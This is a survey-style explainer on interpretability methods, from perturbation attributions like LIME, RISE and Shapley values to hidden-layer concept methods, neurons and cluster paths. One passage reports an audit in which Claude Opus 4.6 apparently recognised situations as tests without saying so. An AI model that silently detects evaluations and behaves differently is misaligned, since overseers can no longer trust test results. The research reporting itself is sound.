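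*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, ignoring the smoothing, the score is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel. A pixel with no influence therefore scores the overall average, not zero, so only the differences within a map are informative. In one example, a ResNet identified a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE did better than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion scores, which test a map by removing or restoring its top pixels. Jia and colleagues use RISE as a control when comparing architectures.

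### "Not bad", worked by hand

A small model shows why two weights are positive in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, "This is not bad." Suppose the model outputs 1 (positive) if "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise.

We can add the two words in either order. Adding "not" first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The average change is 1/2, so "not" gets 1/2, and by symmetry "bad" does too.

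An equally weighted linear fit to the four possible copies gives each word 0.5 as well, with an intercept of −0.25.

| Words present | Model's output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0.25 |
| "bad" only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The fit predicts 0.75 for the actual sentence, while the model outputs 1. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared distances of the outputs from their average add up to 0.75, so the fit accounts for two thirds of the variation (an R-squared of 2/3).

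The model's one rule is that the two words count only together, and the explanation omits it. Two different models would get the same word scores. One outputs 1 if either word is present, and the other adds 0.5 for each word. In both, the Shapley values are 1/2 each and the linear fit gives 0.5 per word. A user therefore can't predict from the word scores what will happen if someone deletes "not" from the sentence. The original model's output falls to 0, the either-word model's stays at 1, and the additive model's drops to 0.5.

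LIME would not normally weight the four copies equally. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weight of each word rises from 0.5 towards 1. A weight of 1 correctly describes the effect of removing one word, but it also shows that the neighbourhood size, a setting few readers see, can double the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear for a faithful linear explanation even close to the input, and suggest telling the user how well the surrogate fits.

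Scoring "not bad" as a single part would solve the problem here, since the pair would score 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores fail even for simple functions of one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups in general. But the user still has to find the right groups, and even a 20-word sentence contains 190 pairs.

### Inputs the model was never meant to see

Removing "not" from "This is not bad" leaves a grammatical sentence, but most deletions leave fragments, and greying out superpixels leaves holes in photographs. The model's training data contained few such inputs, so its outputs for them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. Altering an input can also add evidence that wasn't in the original. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if part of a photograph shows through an oval opening in a plain canvas, a classifier may label the image "balloon".

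For text, one remedy is to have a language model write a fluent replacement for the masked words, as *LIME-LLM* (2026) does. This raised its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate one group from another, by 34 to 135% over ordinary LIME. It often did better than integrated gradients too. But the replacement has its own meaning, so if "not" becomes "really", the change in output reflects the new word as well as the loss of the old one.

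There is no neutral way to represent an absent part of an input. RISE multiplies pixels by zero, and *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that this is the same as choosing a fixed baseline image, which depends on what zero stands for after the software has rescaled the colours. As with integrated gradients, the method would miss the importance of a patch that already had the baseline colour. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, gave an object detector an entirely black image, and it still returned boxes and class scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such choices that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to publish the baseline along with the heat map.

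### Correlated features

A method can also fill in the missing part of an input with values from real data instead of a fixed baseline. The marginal approach takes these values from a randomly chosen example, regardless of the rest of the input. The conditional approach uses only examples that match the parts still present.

When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional approaches can give different answers about which feature the model uses. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show dogs, and every dog photograph has a coloured patch that no other photograph has. The classifier outputs 1 if the patch is present and 0 otherwise, so its expected output is 0.5 when nothing is known about a photograph. Under the marginal approach, revealing only the dog leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the patch gets all the credit (0.5) and the dog gets none. Under the conditional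 approach, a dog implies a patch, so revealing only the dog raises the expected output to 1. The dog and the patch then each have a Shapley value of 0.25, which gives the dog half the credit even though the classifier doesn't use it.

The conditional approach avoids unnatural inputs, but here only an unnatural input, a picture of a dog without a patch, can distinguish the two explanations, and the data contain no such picture. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional approach, but they suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal approach. A user may not know which approach a given chart uses.

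Correlation also makes explanations hard to reproduce after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no overall ranking of them can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They describe a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio could swap places as the top factor from one training run to the next. Rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Each ranking may be correct for its own model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about borrowers.

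### Regions, noise and cost

The choice of parts affects the scores even with the same model and baseline. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" only when both the patch and the whole dog are visible. If the user treats the dog as one region, the dog and the patch each get a Shapley value of 0.5. If the user cuts the dog into nine regions, all ten parts get 0.1, and the patch no longer stands out. Some behaviour can't be explained by any choice of regions. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no pattern of present and absent superpixels can explain, because the tone covers the whole picture.

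Random sampling adds noise. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this noise because it gives less weight to copies that are far from the original input. However, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) reports that later work has documented unstable results across repeated runs on the same input. Sampling noise can also cause speckled backgrounds in RISE maps. More queries reduce the noise slowly, since halving the noise in an average takes four times as many.

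Explaining a large network from its inputs and outputs alone takes a lot of computation, because the network has to be run many times. For each photograph, RISE ran VGG on 4,000 masked copies and a ResNet on 8,000. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, consider query-only methods barely applicable to modern deep networks. An organisation that needs many explanations can train a second network to predict the Shapley values directly, as FastSHAP does, but it then has to check that network too.

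A developer can also deliberately build a model for which explanations of this kind are misleading.

### An impossibility theorem

More queries would remove the noise, but they wouldn't fix the problem in the "not bad" example. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about what users can infer from a score. They consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature of an input changed by up to δ. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help.

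The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values further than δ from it. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

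Now take any two ways in which the model might behave near the input, such as rising with income or falling with it, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of recognising the second behaviour, and specificity its chance of recognising the first, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

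A model whose only feature is income shows why. Suppose the output is 0.3 at the baseline income and 0.8 at the applicant's income. Completeness then requires a score of 0.5, the difference between the two outputs. But the output may still be rising at the applicant's income, or it may have peaked earlier and be falling. The applicant is asking about this slope, while the score depends only on the outputs at the two incomes. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the family has both.

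The theorem concerns the worst case, which trained networks might avoid. The paper tested whether explanation methods could tell, for networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was near chance on images, but the features there were single pixels, which few people want explained.

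The result does not apply if the model is known to be linear, since most methods then give the right answer. It does not cover LIME or RISE, which are not complete in general. It needs features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly cover words that are either present or absent, though the three models for "not bad" show a similar failure. It also does not address how to divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, a question that Shapley values do answer.

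Integrated gradients also fail, even though they use the network's internals, so these failures are not a reason to prefer gradients to queries. The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose needs only queries. The user states a specific question and tests it by running the model on many nearby inputs. They calculate that, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels of a watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits questions about a few features.

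### Language models behind an API

According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), closed language models return text and sometimes its probability, but none is known to provide its internal states. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) therefore calls model-agnostic methods "the only viable option" for explaining them.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, a difficulty that image classifiers don't have. A change in the answer after a change in the prompt may therefore be chance. This variation also affects Shapley values, which add up to the prediction only if v(S), the value assigned to a subset S of the inputs, is the same number every time it appears in the calculation. *llmSHAP* (2025) finds that storing the first answer for each subset restores this property. Averaging many answers makes the scores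 steadier but does not restore the property if the software draws new answers each time it needs v(S).

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which measures how much each word or word fragment in a prompt affects a model's answers, taking their randomness into account. It needs only the ability to sample answers and an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. The method replaces each word or fragment with its nearest neighbours in the embedding, one at a time, and collects a set of answers to the original prompt and to each altered prompt. It then compares how much the answers differ between sets with how much they differ within a set. A word scores low if swapping it makes no difference beyond chance. The method also reports a p-value, the probability of a difference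 at least this large if the swap had no effect.

Replacing words with their neighbours avoids broken sentences, but it tests only whether a slightly different word would have mattered, which is narrower than what deletion tests. It also takes about 10,000 calls to the model for a 100-word prompt, with five neighbours per word and 20 answers per modified prompt.

The scores' accuracy is hard to judge because nobody knows the correct ones. When Rauba and colleagues ranked words by influence for seven models, the rank correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached only 0.14. They take this as a sign that the method detects real differences between models, but noise would also produce low correlations, and they found that rankings fluctuate when the number of answers is small. In their clinical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically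 significant effect. They read this as evidence of a stable model, but a test with too few answers would give the same result.

Cheaper methods query a substitute for the model being explained. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, take the closed model's answer as given and use a small open model to calculate which parts of the prompt make that answer likely. This saves most of the API calls, but the scores then describe the open model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models from four families by removing parts of the input one at a time. Overall, the models' answers matched much more often than the parts of the input that had produced them, though the gap narrowed or reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. A substitute therefore needs to be checked against the target model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*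 does this with a statistical test of whether the two models behave alike near the input being explained.

Outsiders have good reason to use query-only methods when they have no alternative, but that does not make the scores more faithful. They can, however, choose what to ask. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a request for legal advice in which the answer is sensitive to the person's name. An auditor who suspects this can change only the name, collect enough answers to rule out chance, and compare the advice, without needing a score for every word.

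## Explaining a model from its hidden layers

An auditor has to think of names as a possible influence before testing whether a person's name affects a network's advice. Someone who has the network's files can also search its activations for patterns that nobody thought to test. But an activation is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so explanations based on hidden layers need extra steps to turn them into something people can read.

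### From activations to concepts

Poché and colleagues describe four steps, which their library carries out for language models. The first three find and label concepts. First, the user splits the network at a chosen layer, F(x) = h(g(x)), runs a dataset through g and stores the activations g(x). Second, a learning procedure finds recurring patterns in these activations and treats each one as a concept. The pipeline can then describe any activation by how strongly each concept is present in it. Third, a person or a language model labels each concept, usually after looking at the inputs in which it is strongest.

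The fourth step estimates how much each concept matters for the output. One common estimate multiplies a concept's strength by the gradient of the output with respect to that strength. If the "patch" concept has strength 5 in a photograph and the dog score rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of strength, the concept's estimated contribution is 4. As with pixels, this estimate can mislead when the score has levelled off.

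Poché and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it lets a person simulate the model, which is a demanding standard. A person can do this by using the input to predict each concept's strength, then using those strengths to predict the output. A good label helps with the first prediction, and a good importance estimate helps with the second.

Their worked example uses a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 100 news texts. It learns 20 concepts from the activations at one early layer and uses a second language model to label them, which takes less than three minutes on a desktop graphics card. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". These four labels describe different patterns, but a reader could hardly use the labels to tell them apart.

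### Concepts given in advance

The user can also choose the concepts and look for them in the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a layer's activation a. It computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where w · a is a weighted sum of the numbers in a, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

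where y is 1 for inputs that contain the concept and 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new pictures, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A concept activation vector is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2018, trained a linear classifier and used the direction at right angles to its boundary. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, subtract averages instead:

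v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

To estimate the concept's importance, Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, calculates how the class score changes for each of the class's pictures when the activation moves slightly in the direction v. This is the dot product of the score's gradient and v. TCAV reports the share of pictures for which this value is positive.

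Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (5, 1) for photographs with the patch and (1, 2) for those without. The vector is (4, −1). If the gradient of the dog score at one photograph is (0.8, 0.1), the result is 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.1, so moving the activation towards "patch" raises the dog score. If the result is positive for 90 of 100 dog photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

A successful probe shows only that the layer contains the information. Later layers may ignore it, which is why the gradient matters.

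The example pictures also affect the vector. If every photograph of floppy ears also has a patch, the vector for "floppy ears" will point partly towards the patch. Elisha and colleagues therefore segment the images and build their vectors from the region that shows the concept. On three convolutional networks, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.68 to new examples of the concept, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole images. Segmentation can't help if the user never thinks of the patch, in which case the pipeline has to discover concepts in the activations.

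### Concepts learned from the activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a few patterns that add up to the observed activations. Let A be a table with one row per activation. The method finds two smaller tables, U and V, that minimise

‖A − UV‖², with no negative numbers in U or V

Each row of V is a concept, and each row of U gives the concepts' strengths in one activation. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add together, not cancel. For example, the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 5) come from the concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The first activation is twice the first concept, the second is three times the second concept, and the third is the sum of the first two activations. The method requires activations without negative values. Semi-NMF, which the news example used, allows negative values in A and V but not in the strengths.

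Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, used factorisation to find six concepts for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They first multiplied the activations by an attribution score to focus the factorisation on whatever had raised the class's score. They represented each concept by a small crop from a photograph. To test the six concepts for a class, they took crops only from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes, stacked them into one image and ran the network on it. For "basketball", the crops came from pictures that a ResNet50 had labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, and the network labelled the combined image "basketball". The test succeeded for 710 of the 1,000 classes when the concepts came from the last convolutional layer.

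That is strong evidence that the concepts matter to the network, because the crops had not produced the answer in their original pictures. It does not show that ordinary basketball photographs get their label in the same way. Some explanations also failed. The concepts for "Alaskan Malamute" gave that breed a probability of only 0.14, against 0.37 for "Eskimo dog", and Herdt and Otero Baguer concluded that they had explained a more generic dog.

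A sparse autoencoder usually learns many more concepts than the layer has neurons, but uses only a few of them for each activation. It is a small network that computes concept strengths c from the activation a and then rebuilds the activation from them:

c = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Dc + d

Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ c_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation â, and the second penalises using many concepts. λ determines how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. The columns of D, which are the concepts, must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second term without using fewer concepts, by shrinking every strength and enlarging every column to match. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. One early sparse autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 concepts, including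 DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

Factorisation and sparse autoencoders are both fitted to rebuild the network's activation, not its output. Leaving out a pattern with small values adds little to the squared error, so the learning step may discard it even if the output depends on it. Users can check for this by putting the rebuilt activation back into the network and seeing whether the output changes.

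A newer approach combines the second and third steps. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without mentioning it in its output. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

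### Single neurons as concepts

The simplest way to get concepts is to use the neurons themselves, which requires no learning step. Researchers largely gave this up because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* justifies sparse autoencoders similarly, arguing that features would naturally correspond to single neurons, but the network has to fit them into too small a space.

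In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the same company, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits, it estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

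Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The inputs seem unrelated only to someone who hasn't seen the intermediate steps. Architecture also affected how many neurons were easy to interpret. Almost none were in InceptionV1's last layer, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data.

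The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter reader could count these as separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some combined unrelated functions. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. The agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons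 more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence for the descriptions, since a vague one would be of little use in writing such passages.

In November, Anthropic published separate evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though its inputs have little in common. The 1% figure therefore supports Cammarata's conclusion but does not confirm the 90% figure, which measures something else.

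A network can be hard to read even if each of its neurons is readable, because there may be too many of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within that limit. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

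Other researchers thought Cammarata's conclusions went too far. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both objections could hold even if most neurons are readable, because labelling each neuron does not explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

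The findings make neurons a reasonable first choice of concepts for a pipeline, especially when there is no budget for training a sparse autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested them in use. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

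### Cluster paths

Most of these methods describe one layer at a time. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, describe an input by the groups it falls into at several layers. Their method runs training examples through the network and applies k-means to each chosen layer's activations. K-means divides the activations into K groups, or clusters, so as to minimise

Σ ‖a − μ(a)‖²

where μ(a) is the average of the cluster that contains a. Each new input then goes to the nearest average at every layer, and the cluster numbers form its path. An input that falls into cluster 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2→5→1. The hypothesis is that inputs on the same path go through the same intermediate concepts. To find out what those are, the user looks at pictures that share a path.

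Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose four metrics for the result.

| Metric | Calculation | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Path complexity | K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L, for L layers | There are many possible paths, so the explanation is harder to follow |
| Weighted purity | Share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path | Inputs on a path usually belong to the same class |
| Decision-alignment faithfulness | Share of inputs for which a separate classifier, given only the path, predicts the network's answer | The path keeps most of the information that determines the answer |
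| Path agreement | Average share of layers at which an altered input stays in its original cluster | Small changes to the input rarely change the path |

The separate classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

#### The coloured-patch test

The first test closely resembles the patch classifier. Kroeger and Bindschaedler took small photographs of cats and dogs and added a red patch to cats and a blue one to dogs 90% of the time. A convolutional network trained on these pictures was right on 96.5% of similar test pictures. A network that relied on colour alone would be right on the 90% that followed this pattern and on about half of the rest, or 95%. When the experimenters randomised the patch colours, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

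They then built paths through three hidden layers, with two clusters each, and the output layer, with three. Three of the 24 possible paths accounted for all but a few of 10,000 pictures.

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few other colours |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

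Nearly all the cats are on a path with red patches, but this proves little, because most cats have red patches and a network that recognised cats properly would also group them together. The exceptions are more informative, and they were grouped by their patches. At least 36 of the 41 dogs on the red path had a red patch, and at least 50 of the 52 cats on the blue path had a blue one.

The hidden layers added almost nothing to this result. Each of the three paths ends in a different cluster at the output layer, so that cluster alone identifies the path. In the hidden layers, pictures with red patches and those with mixed colours fall into the same clusters. Someone with only the network's output scores could have sorted the pictures into the same three groups.

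Weighted purity was 0.96 on the ordinary test pictures and 0.54 after randomisation, almost the same as the accuracy figures. This is unsurprising because purity compares paths with the true classes, and here the paths nearly determine the network's answers. Heat maps from several gradient methods, including integrated gradients, also highlighted the red and blue patches. The test shows that cluster paths can reveal a known shortcut, but not that they reveal more than simpler methods.

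#### Hair colour

The second test used a convolutional network that sorts photographs of celebrities into five classes: bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair. It classified 87% of its test pictures correctly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered three hidden layers and the output layer. With 15 clusters at the output and five at each hidden layer, the random forest matched about 90% of the network's answers. Forty common paths covered 93% of the predictions.

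The pictures on these paths suggest several cues besides hair. One path for grey hair consists of men in formal suits, while another includes both men and women and has pink and yellow tints. Two paths for blond hair differ only at the first clustered layer. One contains mostly women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, including several brown-haired people the network mislabelled as blond. The other contains platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the pictures shown. A developer could change the backgrounds and check whether the network's answers change.

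Kroeger and Bindschaedler's main figure of 96% path agreement under random noise applies to mild noise. Agreement was at least 97% up to a noise level of 0.1, fell to 90% at 0.25, and was below 40% from 0.5 upwards. At 0.25, 93% of the network's answers were still correct. Similarly, shifting the pictures by up to 5% of their width and height changed about a fifth of the cluster assignments but only 9% of the answers.

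Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal representation is changing before its answers do. That is possible, but k-means draws sharp boundaries between clusters, so an activation near a boundary can switch clusters after a tiny change. Measuring how far the activations moved would help distinguish the two explanations.

#### A vision transformer and unfamiliar inputs

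Clustering every layer of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet would have produced far too many paths, so Kroeger and Bindschaedler used three of the 12 transformer layers, with 20 clusters each, and the output layer, with 100. This allows 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred. Someone who inspected the 1,000 most common paths would cover only 47% of the pictures.

A language model labelled the clusters by comparing paths that differed at only one layer. At the first layer it suggested labels such as "Cool blue hues" and "Warm red-orange tones", and at a later layer it separated clear skies from cloudy ones. The readable labels and coverage figures show that the method runs on a transformer, but not that the paths predict the transformer's answers. The output layer has 100 clusters for 1,000 classes, so each cluster covers ten classes on average.

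The paper also uses rare paths to flag inputs unlike the training data, a practical use that does not require anyone to interpret the paths. This version replaces k-means with a different clustering method, applied to six summary statistics per layer, such as the mean and the maximum. The authors trained networks on three datasets and tested whether path rarity could distinguish familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The ROC-AUC was 0.97 for all three, while the best competing method scored 0.94 on faces, 0.96 on house numbers and 0.79 on animals and vehicles. Cluster paths had some advantage, because the authors chose the number of clusters using pictures from a collection that also supplied one of the seven sets of unfamiliar pictures.

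### What the extra layers added

In the hair-colour test, the random forest matched 71% of the network's answers when it had only the output layer's cluster, with five clusters available. Adding the hidden layers' clusters raised this to 81%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the intermediate layers give valuable context about the network's decisions.

The output layer contains the five class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score, so the unclustered scores predict the answer 100% of the time. Reducing them to one of five cluster numbers loses so much detail that the forest predicts the answer only 71% of the time. The hidden layers then restore some of that detail.

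Five clusters may not be enough for five classes, because k-means groups pictures by how close their scores are, not by which score is highest. Suppose one picture scores 5.1 for black hair and 5.0 for brown, a second scores 5.0 and 5.1, and a third scores 9 and 1. The first two have different answers but almost identical scores, so k-means will probably group them together and the forest will get one of them wrong. The first and third have the same answer but may end up in different clusters. If the first two fall into different clusters at an earlier layer, adding that layer lets the forest tell them apart, although the original scores were already enough to do that.

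The other results fit this explanation. With the hidden layers included, increasing the number of output clusters from five to ten raised the score from 81% to 88%, and 15 clusters raised it to about 90%. Using more output clusters therefore raised the score about as much as adding the three hidden layers had. The hidden layers alone scored 78%, more than the output layer's 71%, but they had up to 125 combinations of clusters, compared with five clusters for the output layer. A fairer comparison would give the output layer alone as many clusters as the full path has combinations.

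The full output scores determine the answer, so the hidden layers cannot contain any information about it that those scores lack. The rise from 71% to 81% therefore measures how much the hidden layers made up for detail lost from the output scores, rather than insight into how the network reached its answers. A path consisting only of the predicted label would score 100% for faithfulness without explaining how the network reached that label.

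The hidden layers may still be useful, but this metric can't show it. They could distinguish pictures that get the same answer for different reasons, as the two blond paths seem to do. An experimenter could test this by checking whether a picture's path predicts the network's mistakes on new photographs better than the output scores do.

### Layers, numbers of concepts and labels

The user has to choose a layer, and the choice can determine whether the explanation works. In Herdt and Otero Baguer's test with crops from other classes, concepts from the ResNet50's last convolutional layer succeeded for 71% of classes, compared with 30% for those from an earlier layer. Crop size may explain part of the difference, since the crops were 74 pixels wide for the last layer and 32 for the earlier one. The best layer can also differ between architectures. Elisha and colleagues found that the last layer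 gave the best concept vectors for a ResNet50 but the worst for a vision transformer, for which the middle layer was best.

The number of concepts involves a similar choice. Kroeger and Bindschaedler increase the number of clusters until faithfulness stops rising, but this ties the choice to a metric that rewards detail even when the detail is meaningless. In the patch test, they chose three output clusters because a third group kept appearing in trials. With only two, the mixed colours would have been split between the red and blue groups, making the pattern harder to see.

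Labels can fail even when the concepts are good. Poché and colleagues warn that labels from language models depend heavily on the prompt. They can be too general to distinguish concepts or too specific to be useful. Some labels for the vision transformer were as broad as "forms", "shapes" and "light". When a concept makes no sense, the network may have learned something confused, the learning step may have combined unrelated patterns, or the label may be wrong. Poché and colleagues say that researchers lack ways to tell which. The tests that Tigges and colleagues applied to neurons would at least expose bad labels, because a good label should let someone predict when the concept will be active.

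### Correlation and cause

A pattern in the activations may accompany an answer without contributing to it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say cluster paths provide "statistical correlation as opposed to causal" evidence. The warm backgrounds on the blond path may have caused the mistakes, or they may just be common in photographs of people with light brown hair.

Access to the network makes a direct test possible. If v is a concept's direction, scaled to length one, and s is its strength in an activation a, the user can remove the concept by computing

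a′ = a − s v

The user then runs the rest of the network on a′ and compares h(a′) with h(a). If removing "warm background" changes the answer from blond to brown, the network was using that direction. The direction may still represent more than a warm background, and removing it may produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. Query-only methods may likewise produce unrealistic inputs when they delete parts of a picture.

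Even a pipeline with a causal step needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for running many tests at once. Méloux and colleagues note that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

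A layer with random weights still passes on much of its input, so a probe may well detect a feature such as a red patch in its activations. The user should therefore run the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the network. If the explanations look as good as those for the trained network, they describe the data or the method rather than what the network learned.

### Rewriting the steps for each architecture

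ConEx shows how much of a concept pipeline can depend on the architecture. A language model first lists candidate visual features for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model then finds these features in photographs, and the pipeline builds a concept activation vector for each feature that occurs often enough and covers enough of the object.

ConEx also produces heat maps for convolutional networks. It locates each concept in the image and combines that location with layer-wise relevance propagation. Then it weights each concept by how much the class probability falls when it blanks out the concept's region. On a ResNet50, the maps scored 59.1 in an insertion test, against 58.0 for the next-best method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. In a user study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right explanation 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the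 better of two earlier concept methods.

Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts like these may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. That could be a disadvantage for an auditor. A language model asked for the typical features of a dog is unlikely to propose a coloured patch, so ConEx would probably miss the patch classifier's shortcut.

ConEx uses the same proposed concepts and the same subtraction of averages for every architecture, but how it gets the activations for a region depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network, blanking out everything outside the region creates artificial edges. ConEx therefore passes a mask through the network along with the picture, keeps only activations that come from inside the region, and fills in a narrow border at the first layer. In a vision transformer, removing tiles would disrupt self-attention, so ConEx runs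 the whole picture through the network and averages the activations of the tiles that overlap the region at the sixth of 12 layers. By that point, self-attention has mixed in information from other tiles, so a vector for "floppy ears" may still contain some information about the background.

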